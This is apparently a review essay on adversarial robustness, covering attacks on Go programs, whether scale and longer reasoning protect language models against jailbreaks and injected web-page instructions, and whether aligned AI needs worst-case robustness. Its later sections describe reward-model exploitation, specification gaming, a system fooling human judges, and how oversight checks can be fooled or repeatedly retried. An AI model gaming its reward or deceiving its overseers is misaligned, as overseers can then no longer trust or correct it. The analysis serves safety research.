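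Defending against the attack looked simple once it was known, since a novice can learn to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second, the team's own, was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

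Each defence was then tested against newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions | Ring capture | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
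| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring capture | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs usually beat the adversaries they had trained against, but they lost to new versions of the same trick in which the size of the ring or the stones inside it had changed. Those changes hardly matter to a human player. The programs had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general danger. The defences did make attacks require more computation. Examining more positions also helped, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows, but not enough for most of these programs.

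### Larger language models

Language models have become much more capable as developers have made them larger. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are also more robust. They trained two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Their attacks added a short piece of text to each input. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified an input that it had classified correctly without the added text.

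Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model was more vulnerable than another about one-fiftieth its size, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. The larger models could do these tasks at least as well as the smaller ones, so the results fit the view that accuracy and robustness are separate.

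Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. But these models had already undergone safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it. Their own adversarial training supports this, since larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to under 20%.

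Larger models' robustness also carried over better to changed attacks. The team trained Pythia models against text added at the end of the input, then tested them with the text inserted 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But when the added text came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably.

### Longer reasoning

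Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers can let them work for longer. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether this extra computation makes models harder to attack. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models from 2024, without adversarially training them for the study's tasks. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a passage written by the attacker. In others, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained the attacker's instructions.

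In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so this is the clearest case here of ordinary progress making models more robust. It is some evidence that ordinary performance and robustness are not strictly separate goals, at least for models that can check their own work.

The benefit of more reasoning depended on having a clear rule to check. When the task was to refuse harmful requests, attackers could often word a request so that even human judges disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. More reasoning did not reliably stop such attacks. Zaremba and colleagues also found cases in which the first increases in reasoning made an attack more likely to succeed, perhaps because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

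In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) later reported that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust if attackers cannot see the reasoning, but consistently makes them less robust if attackers can. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. On that evidence, longer reasoning adds to the benefit of adversarial training but cannot simply replace it.

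### Whether scale favours the attacker or the defender

Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much attackers need to keep fooling a spam detector on 2% of inputs while the defender does more adversarial training. For a model of any given size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain that success rate without doubling its own. The attacker's advantage was greater when the attack differed from those used in training.

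Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage over the defender shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, a large enough model would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. But they observed the trend only up to about 12 billion parameters, and only against attacks that existed at the time.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. Attacks on the larger models took more computation, but those models were not necessarily harder to fool to the same degree, and the benefit of size varied between attacks. Some of that extra computation is needed just to run a larger model on each query. Howe and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, before any adversarial training, withstood similar numbers of attack steps.

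In Go, too, attackers needed less computation than defenders. The adversary that won 81% of games against the program produced by the nine-round defence used less than 5% of that program's training computation. Within those nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that ways to find varied attacks with less computation could help defenders, who could then train against many more of them. So far, extra computation has helped attackers more than defenders when model size is fixed, and no experiment has shown that making models larger reverses this.

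## Whether robustness belongs to what a model should learn

Robustness requires more data and computation and often lowers accuracy, and ordinary progress in machine learning has produced only part of it. Whether developers should pursue the rest depends on what they want a model to learn. A person who labels photographs "dog" wants the model to recognise dogs, and treats low test error as a sign that it does. On one view, a classifier that stops recognising a dog after a change no person can notice has failed at its task, even if nobody ever attacks it. Opponents answer that patterns invisible to people may still predict the label, that the usual perturbation sets resemble few real attacks, and that robust training can teach a model to ignore changes that matter.

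### A task without its meaning

In his lecture, Mądry asks the audience to see a classification task as a network does, by replacing the class names "dog" and "cat" with the nonsense words "tap" and "toc". Someone who knew only which pictures go with which word would use any pattern that separated the two groups, and would have no reason to prefer the shape of an ear to a faint texture. Mądry calls both equally valid ways of classifying. He describes adversarial examples as "a human phenomenon", because the change that turns "dog" into "cat" looks meaningless only to people, who already know what cats look like.

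Although this could be used to defend fragile networks, Mądry concludes that developers who want a network to use the features people use must impose this during training through a prior, which is an assumption the learning procedure starts with before it sees any data. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) give convolutional layers as an older example, since these assume that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. A perturbation set can also act as a prior. If it contains only changes that people ignore, adversarial training pushes the network to ignore them too.

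On this reading, the maximum in the formula for adversarial risk need not represent an attacker. Mądry compares the adversary to a "human critic". On his needle-in-a-haystack slide, he claims only that fragility is compatible with what developers "currently" want. He ends the lecture by asking whether the highest possible accuracy is really the right notion of generalisation.

### Features that look more human

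If adversarial training makes networks use images more like people do, this should be visible in their gradients. Tsipras and colleagues computed these gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The resulting pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

The team also let the attack make much larger changes than those used in training, raising the l2 limit from 0.314 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 1 to 40 on Restricted ImageNet. Attacks on ordinary networks still produced what looked like noisy copies of the original, while attacks on robust networks produced pictures that people could often take for members of another class.

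Engstrom and colleagues used the method behind Ilyas and colleagues' robustified images. They altered one photograph until the network's last-layer values for it, called its representation, nearly matched those for a second photograph. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the first one. With a robust network, it came to resemble the second, even when the second showed something from a class absent from the training data. When they limited how much the first photograph could change, they could closely match a robust network's representation of the second only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training.

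Most of this evidence is pictures that the researchers judged by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments "only exploratory". Some of the effect is unsurprising, because a network trained to ignore tiny changes should have less noisy gradients. The results far beyond the training limit and on unfamiliar classes are stronger evidence, because the training objective did not require them.

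### The size of a network's concept

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far a network's concepts differ from human ones. They define a network's concept of "cat" as the set of all images to which it gives the label "cat" with a probability above 0.9, and call this set a perceptual manifold. Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled it:

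1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient to raise the probability of "cat", keeping all values between 0 and 1.
3. Stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9, and keep the image.
4. Repeat from fresh noise, and measure in how many directions the collected images vary.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

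where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their principal directions. If CIFAR-10 images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the other 3,062, the ratio would be 10. If they also had a thousandth of that variance in each of the other directions, it would be about 17. A second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. For the networks' concepts, this method gives only a lower bound.

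For the human concept, the team used ordinary photographs of each class as a stand-in. The participation ratios were roughly as follows:

| Network and images | Dimensions available | Network's concept | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 |
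| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 |

The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so its concept consists of the images that score above a threshold. The team calls the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten points along each direction has 10^10 points in ten dimensions and 10^3060 points in 3,060 dimensions.

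A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so an attacker should need only a small change to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues therefore predicted that the concepts of more robust networks would have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random images. They found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which was trained to reduce dimension, and again on ImageNet. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these concepts had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every concept had a dimension of at least 1,397 and all the samples looked like noise.

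They infer that no network can become fully robust until its concepts are about as low-dimensional as human ones. The correlation supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the sampling starts from noise and stops early. If a small change is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the sample is still close to that noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension is therefore partly another sign that the network is easy to fool. A better test of cause and effect would be to train a network specifically to have low-dimensional concepts and then attack it.

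The thresholds also make these concepts rather odd. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give the correct label of a test photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, so most photographs of real cats fall outside their concept of "cat". CLIP's threshold was a similarity of 0.6, but ordinary photographs typically reach about 0.3 for a vague description. When the team gave CLIP a string of gibberish, the resulting concept had about the same dimension as the concepts for meaningful phrases.

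The study also did not test any people. Someone who sees a cat in a photograph also sees one in every imperceptibly altered copy, and together these copies vary slightly in all 3,072 directions. A collection of photographs does not include these copies. Adding them would hardly affect the participation ratio, because they vary so little, but it could greatly raise an estimate based on nearest neighbours. The samples are less open to dispute, because no person would confidently call these noise images cats.

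### Patterns that people cannot see

Using human perception as the standard assumes that a model should not rely on what people cannot see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions this in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. He accepts from Ilyas and colleagues' experiments that some non-robust features predict labels, and asks whether they might be properties of the world that only an "alien" perception can detect. Many animals have one more type of colour-detecting cell than most people do, so a bird may see a striking and real pattern in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most of us.

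Buckner's scientific example is protein folding. The deep-learning system AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered a prediction competition. Buckner speculates that such systems use complicated patterns spread across the whole protein, much like the non-robust features of images. If so, restricting them to features people can recognise would have made their predictions worse.

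The philosophical problem behind this comes from Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the observations alone which description will hold in future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution made people notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. This gives some reason to trust human judgement about cats and dogs, but much less to trust it about proteins, which no ancestor had to classify.

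However, Buckner does not recommend trusting every predictive pattern, because some are artifacts, which arise from the way an instrument or method processes its input. We can tell from a lens flare in a photograph where the light was, but the flare was not an object in the scene. He suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same pattern, and whether intervening on it changes the thing it is supposed to describe. Even then, whether something counts as an artifact depends on the purpose, and a film director, for example, may want lens flares.

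Robust accuracy cannot replace these checks. Suppose a nature reserve photographs one species mostly with a camera that leaves a faint grid in its pictures, and another species has a faint marking on its wings. Each pattern predicts its species, and an adversary could erase either with an equally small change. Adversarial training would discourage a network from using either pattern, even though only the grid becomes useless when the reserve replaces the camera.

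### Attackers outside the perturbation set

A developer may care nothing about human-like perception and want robustness only for security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the usual perturbation sets serve this purpose badly too. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, and looked for a real system that fitted each case:

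| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can distinguish from the original | None found |
| A changed copy with the same content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to evade a copyright detector |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that delivers certain content | Spam or malware |
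| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but the team found no case in which an attacker needed a change to be undetectable. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

To show how much a small pixel limit leaves out, the team attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2017, which had resisted many attempts to fool it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They reduced the network's accuracy to zero by changing only the background, leaving the digit clearly readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

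Gilmer and colleagues criticised work on security and exempted research with other motives. But the MNIST result also weakens the case for robustness as a prior. People easily ignore a line drawn beside a digit, but the line falls outside a small limit on pixel changes, as slight shifts of the whole picture usually do. A network can therefore be robust to changes within the usual limit and still be robust to only a small part of what people ignore.

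They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and simply submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, dissented in a separate subsection. He argued that for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Developers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present and weigh the two kinds of accuracy accordingly:

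expected accuracy = (1 − q) × standard accuracy + q × robust accuracy

where q is the share of inputs that come from an attacker. For Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at a limit of 8/255, adversarial training pays off only if q is above about 23%. Compared with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied, which has 94.78% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study pays off once q exceeds about 1.5%. A more accurate ordinary network would raise that figure, but robustness at this limit now costs much less accuracy than it did in 2018. The calculation still assumes that attackers stay within the limit.

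### Networks that ignore too much

Ignoring a change is a mistake if the change alters the correct answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how much ordinary networks ignore. They built an image network that can be run backwards to recover the exact image from its full output. For ImageNet, only 1,000 of the output numbers, the class scores, determine the label.

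Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with the network's other outputs from a second image, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. This network had an error rate of 29.5%, close to that of standard designs, and a gradient search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet152. In a 100-dimensional version of the two-spheres task, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer of a network with 100% test accuracy.

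They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that is relevant to it. To fix this, they add a second classifier to predict the label from the disregarded numbers. They then train the main network until the second classifier fails, which forces information about the class into the scores.

Adversarial training can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports changes within the usual kind of limit that alter the true label but not the model's answer. Classifiers trained to be robust within such limits were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones. The title of *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise presents excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity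 as a trade-off.

This can happen on MNIST. Turning k black pixels white moves an image an l2 distance of √k, so a limit of 4 lets an adversary draw a stroke of 16 pixels, roughly enough to turn a 1 into a 7. A network robust within this limit has to give both images the same label. Tsipras and colleagues used a limit of 4 to produce their pictures, but noted that nobody could train against changes large enough to alter the class.

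These findings need not contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found that robust networks were less likely to represent very different images in the same way. The effect of adversarial training depends on how far apart the images are. It can stop a network from confusing a dog with a very different image of a cat, and still make it ignore a real difference between two images that lie within the attack limit of each other. Ignoring real differences is a danger on CIFAR-10 too, where people judged that attacks at the usual limit had spoiled about 7% of the test photographs.

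### People under time pressure

The appeal to human perception also assumes that adversarial changes don't affect people. Buckner cites a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered images fooled people who had limited time to look at them. For example, people often mistook a slightly altered image of a cat for a dog. This suggests that networks and people share some weaknesses, but it does not show that people would make the same mistakes if they could look for as long as they liked.

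He also describes a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people adversarial images that looked like nonsense and asked which label a computer would choose. For most images, people guessed the computer's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but cannot separate this from what things are. A person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a classifier can only output one label.

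The standard "robust to whatever people ignore" is therefore incomplete. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people can see a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. A developer has to choose between a person's first impression and their considered judgement. If the aim is to recognise what an object really is, considered judgement is the more natural choice.

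### Robust to what, and for what purpose

Some of these disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. Researchers can photograph the same birds with another camera to find out whether a faint pattern comes from the birds rather than the camera. They can ask people whether an allowed change has altered what a picture shows. They can also test whether training a network against small pixel changes teaches it to ignore other changes that people ignore. This training failed to do so for lines drawn across MNIST digits.

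Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Salvatore and colleagues call it a "concession" to accept that networks rely on non-robust features, because they want machine vision to work like human vision. Buckner is willing to consider such features wherever they improve prediction and control, even if people never understand them. Experiments can show what a developer would give up with each choice, but not which aim the developer should have.

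What a model should learn is clearer when its use is specified. A program that describes photographs to blind people should report what a sighted person would see, so it makes a mistake whenever a pattern people cannot see causes it to misreport a visible dog, even if that pattern predicts labels well. A biologist predicting the shapes of proteins wants the correct shape, and has no reason to reject a reliable pattern because people cannot recognise it. A spam filter has to withstand any rewording that still delivers the advertisement, so robustness to small changes is not enough, because spammers can make larger ones.

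## Whether safe AI behaviour requires worst-case robustness

Some AI systems hold conversations, write and run programs, and carry out long tasks, and their developers want them to act on good values throughout. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, disagree about whether this requires worst-case robustness. A system's learned values could guide it well in almost every situation and still have adversarial examples, such as a message that persuades it to do harm or a harmful plan that it rates as excellent. The researchers disagree about whether anything would ever find such examples.

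### Good values without perfect robustness

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that good values cannot require perfect robustness, because people don't have it and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He claims that some inputs, such as extreme pain, starvation and exhaustion, would make anyone act badly, however moral they are.

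Pope thinks the important thing is whether a person or an AI system seeks out or avoids the inputs that would break its values. People don't want to be tortured into betraying their morals, and they take steps to prevent it. An AI system that knew it was vulnerable and wanted to avoid being attacked could do the same. He thinks developers could instil this preference far more easily than they could make a system immune to every attack.

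Pope was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity and that alignment researchers should think like computer security experts. Pope objected that security experts face opponents who adapt. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training method produces good values 99% of the time, nothing in the training process adapts to make it fail more often.

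Pope accepts that some AI systems face opponents. Once a company releases a chatbot, some users look for prompts that make it misbehave, and in 2023 a clever prompt could quickly get past ChatGPT's safeguards. He stresses that users searched for these prompts and that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards them. He therefore treats attacks by users as a separate problem from training a system to have good values.

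Because of this separation, his argument applies better to values than to behaviour. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, the harm is the same whatever the chatbot's values. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a very capable system with good intentions would attract well-resourced attackers, including states.

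Avoiding danger also depends on noticing it. A person knows when someone is torturing them, but a photograph with every pixel changed by up to 8/255 looks like any other photograph. A system can't avoid a specific attack that it doesn't recognise, although it could take general precautions, such as ignoring instructions from unknown sources. Pope says that models already had a weak preference against attacks. His evidence is what ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote when he asked them, and he notes that they could not yet act on this preference.

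Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they are harder to test than models. FAR.AI suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, but that these are hard to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect. An attacker with a copy of a model can try millions of inputs and use the model's gradients to search for ones that make it fail.

### A learned score as the target

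The main argument for worst-case robustness concerns how AI systems are trained, not malicious users. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate each answer. The main system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main system's weights to raise the score.

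Reinforcement learning against a reward model is similar to an adversarial attack. An attacker adjusts an image until a classifier's loss is high, and reinforcement learning adjusts a system until the reward model gives its answers a high score. The reward model may be right about nearly all ordinary answers, but if it gives some bad answers very high scores, training will favour those answers as soon as the system produces them. FAR.AI concludes that exploiting the reward model is part of the system's training objective.

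Training would strengthen any behaviour that happened to exploit an error in the reward model, whether or not the main system had the goal of getting a high score. This would happen even if Pope is right that optimising a network for some objective almost never gives the network the goal of maximising that objective.

A finished system can run into the same problem if it chooses actions by comparing the scores of different plans. Suppose a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist. The mistake hardly matters to a walker who keeps to familiar paths. But a program that compares every route and picks the shortest is likely to send the walker to the missing bridge, because the error makes that route look short. Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, argues more generally that a function can be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through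 unnatural ones.

### One flawed plan in a million

Suppose a score is right about all but one plan in a million. The plans it misjudges are harmful, but each scores higher than any sound plan. If a system uses the score to judge a single random plan, the score has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the system draws ten million random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. On average, ten of the plans are flawed. The chance that at least one is flawed is

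1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^-10 ≈ 99.995%

and whenever the sample contains a flawed plan, the system picks one. The score is equally accurate in both cases, but a search that selects the highest score almost always ends at one of its rare errors.

This result depends on the flawed plans getting very high scores. If their scores followed the same distribution as those of sound plans, the winning plan would be flawed only one time in a million, however many plans the system compared. If the errors only made plans look worse, the search would avoid those plans. Searching is dangerous when some errors are large overestimates, and image networks do make such errors, as Salvatore and colleagues showed with their noise-like "cats".

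A random sample of ten million plans is also a weak search. It would almost certainly miss errors as rare as the earlier linear classifier's, yet an attacker can calculate those errors directly. A system that followed gradients, or reasoned about how its plans would be scored, might likewise find errors far rarer than one in a million.

### Exploited rewards in practice

FAR.AI reports that reward models for language models still gave high scores to gibberish, even when developers kept updating them with new human ratings. To limit the damage, developers penalised the language model for moving too far from its starting version. In another case, a system learned to fool its human judges by appearing to grasp an object without doing so.

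Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call such behaviour specification gaming: satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student getting good marks by copying someone else's homework. The flaw can be in a rule that a person wrote or in a learned reward model.

The gibberish was useless rather than dangerous, and companies have commercial reasons to fix a reward model that produces it. FAR.AI acknowledges that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence, and it doesn't expect exploited systems to cause a catastrophe directly. It worries instead that a flawed reward model could train a much more capable system to pursue the wrong goals. The examples from 2023 and earlier show that training can find errors in a score, but not that the resulting systems would be dangerous.

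### Correcting the score

Developers can correct the reward model during training. When the main system starts giving bad answers that score highly, people rate those answers down and the developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings. The reward model then only has to be accurate about the answers the main system currently gives, which is much easier than being accurate about every possible answer. Pope's advice for preventing bad behaviour is not to reward it. He admits this is hard when developers don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.

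The number of corrections needed depends on how much the reward model learns from each one. Suppose there are a trillion possible plans, of which a million are flawed, and the developers want at most a 1% chance that a search through ten million random plans will include a flawed one. They have to reduce the number of flawed plans to about 1,000. If each correction fixes only one plan, this takes about 999,000 corrections. If each correction fixes half of the remaining flawed plans, it takes ten, or seventeen if the search covers a billion plans.

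Experiments with adversarial training give some support to both possibilities. Larger language models needed fewer rounds of training to resist an attack, but Go programs kept losing to slightly altered versions of tricks they had trained against. FAR.AI adds that the main system may exploit the reward model faster than people can supply corrections, or may learn to fool those people too.

Davis recounts a 2018 exchange about whether developers could remove such errors completely. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work if the network was large enough and had enough data.

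Davis leans towards Christiano's view because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which changes designed to fool adversarially trained image networks also changed what people saw. This suggests that those networks had learned class boundaries similar to human ones. But success with images might not carry over to plans, according to a comment below Davis's essay, because adversarial training requires a perturbation set (the changes an adversary is allowed to make) and correct labels. With photographs, developers can assume that a tiny change leaves the label the same. With plans that could affect the whole world, they can't list every change an optimiser might make or assume that similar plans are equally good. They would have to ask people to judge the plans, which is slow and error-prone.

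In a related proposal, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably low. But the estimator would itself have to be adversarially robust.

### Limiting the search

Another reply is to use the score less aggressively. In the table below, the quality of sound plans is normally distributed and the score measures it accurately. One plan in a million is flawed and, as before, outscores every sound plan.

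| How the system chooses | Typical quality if the plan is sound, in standard deviations above average | Chance of choosing a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| One random plan | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random choice from the top 1,000 of ten million | 4.0 | about 1 in 100 |
| Best of ten million | 5.3 | almost certain |

Choosing the best of 100 random plans gives almost half of the improvement that the largest search appears to offer, with only a small risk of choosing a flawed one. In general, the best of N random plans is at most N times as likely to be flawed as a single random plan. This limit holds no matter how badly the score overrates flawed plans, so it does not require a robust score.

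FAR.AI cites 2022 results by Gao and colleagues in which picking the best of several answers from a language model worked about as well as reinforcement learning and kept the system closer to the original model. This method takes too much computation when the number of answers is large. Imitation learning avoids maximising a score, since the system only copies human examples. FAR.AI considers it one of the approaches least likely to lead to exploitation, but expects it to reach roughly human performance and improve little beyond that.

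Limiting the search therefore sacrifices some performance, and a competitor who searches harder may get better results until they choose a flawed plan. The risk also accumulates over many decisions. A system that picks the best of 100 plans on 10,000 separate occasions has a 63% chance of choosing a flawed plan at least once.

These calculations assume the plans are random draws from a source in which flawed plans are rare. If the system builds its plans by working out what would score well, the limit of N no longer applies.

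### Tolerating a fallible overseer

FAR.AI favours designs that stay safe even when some parts can be fooled. It compares this to computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also restrict what each program may do, so that any remaining bugs do less damage. It estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. These estimates were subjective and used a lenient definition of success, which required only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

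One proposal is to keep the tools that check a system separate from it, so that the system cannot query them and the developers do not train it on their results. However, FAR.AI expects that a company would rarely abandon an expensive system after one failed check, and would probably adjust the training and try again. This gives a bad system more chances to pass. A bad system with a 5% chance of passing each time would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

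Developers can also combine several checks. Suppose each of three checks wrongly accepts one plan in a million. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly accept only one plan in 10^18, and a search through ten million random plans has about one chance in 100 billion of finding one. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the errors may not be independent. If the second check accepts half of the plans that fool the first, and the third accepts half of the plans that fool both, then on average 2.5 of the ten million plans will fool all three, and the search has a 92% chance of finding at least one. FAR.AI therefore recommends checks that work in very different ways, such as testing a model's behaviour and examining its internal workings.

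Separation is harder when an overseer has to supply the training signal. FAR.AI suggests periodically resetting the main system to an earlier saved version and retraining it with the corrected overseer. An attack that fools the overseer once then does no lasting harm, as long as the same attack doesn't fool it again. A large difference between the old and retrained systems would also be a sign that the old one had exploited an error. Retraining takes extra computation, and it doesn't help with errors that neither people nor the updated overseer notice.

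Some mistakes matter much less than others. FAR.AI imagines a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for a crash. The stickers can make the car waste the passenger's time, but the reward model still penalises crashes correctly. Developers could accept errors that only waste time and concentrate on preventing disasters. They would then need a reliable way to recognise disasters in advance, but FAR.AI expects even a robust injury detector to be about as hard to build as other robust classifiers.

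The record of research on image classifiers is a reason to prefer tolerant designs. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini tells alignment researchers to avoid problems that would also require solving adversarial examples. He says his field had made very limited progress on image classifiers after ten years and more than nine thousand papers. One example he gives is a defence published at a leading security conference. Its network had 92% accuracy on unaltered images, and he reduced this to 5% under attack by changing one character in the published attack code.

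Carlini expects language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. He can tell within two days whether a new defence for an image classifier works. He doesn't think anyone can do that for a language model, partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of outputs such as "instructions for building a bomb".

### Whether anything searches for failures

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anything in or around an AI system searches for inputs that make it fail. Without such a search, the probability of failure on ordinary inputs is a reasonable measure of safety, as long as it is low enough for the number of times people will use the system. But even an extremely low probability may offer little protection if something is searching for failures.

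Carlini defends testing with adversaries even when no attacker is expected, arguing that if a determined adversary can't make a system fail, chance won't either. This makes adversarial testing a cautious way to estimate the worst case. But a successful attack shows only that a system could fail, not that it is likely to, because the adversary may have found an input that would never come up by chance.

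Pope believes that developers can keep opponents out of the central task of alignment by not creating a hostile intelligence. He accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent, but a system that does not yet exist cannot interfere with today's training. FAR.AI's argument doesn't require hostility, because ordinary training that maximises a flawed score already searches for the score's errors.

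These positions are partly compatible because they concern different stages. Pope may be right that a finished system with good values doesn't need perfect robustness, and FAR.AI agrees that being exploitable would not necessarily make such a system dangerous. But developers first have to produce that system, and if they train it by maximising a learned score, the score must be accurate on whatever answers training finds, including ones no person would have thought to write.

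After training, whether safe behaviour requires worst-case robustness depends on how the system makes decisions. A person who wants to help a friend usually thinks of a few sensible ways to do it, rather than searching through every possible action for the one that would feel most helpful. An AI system might use its judgement in the same way, and might treat a suspiciously high score as a sign of error. However, a more capable system can consider more options, and any choice between options favours those the system overrates. Whether good values would restrain this search is an open empirical question.
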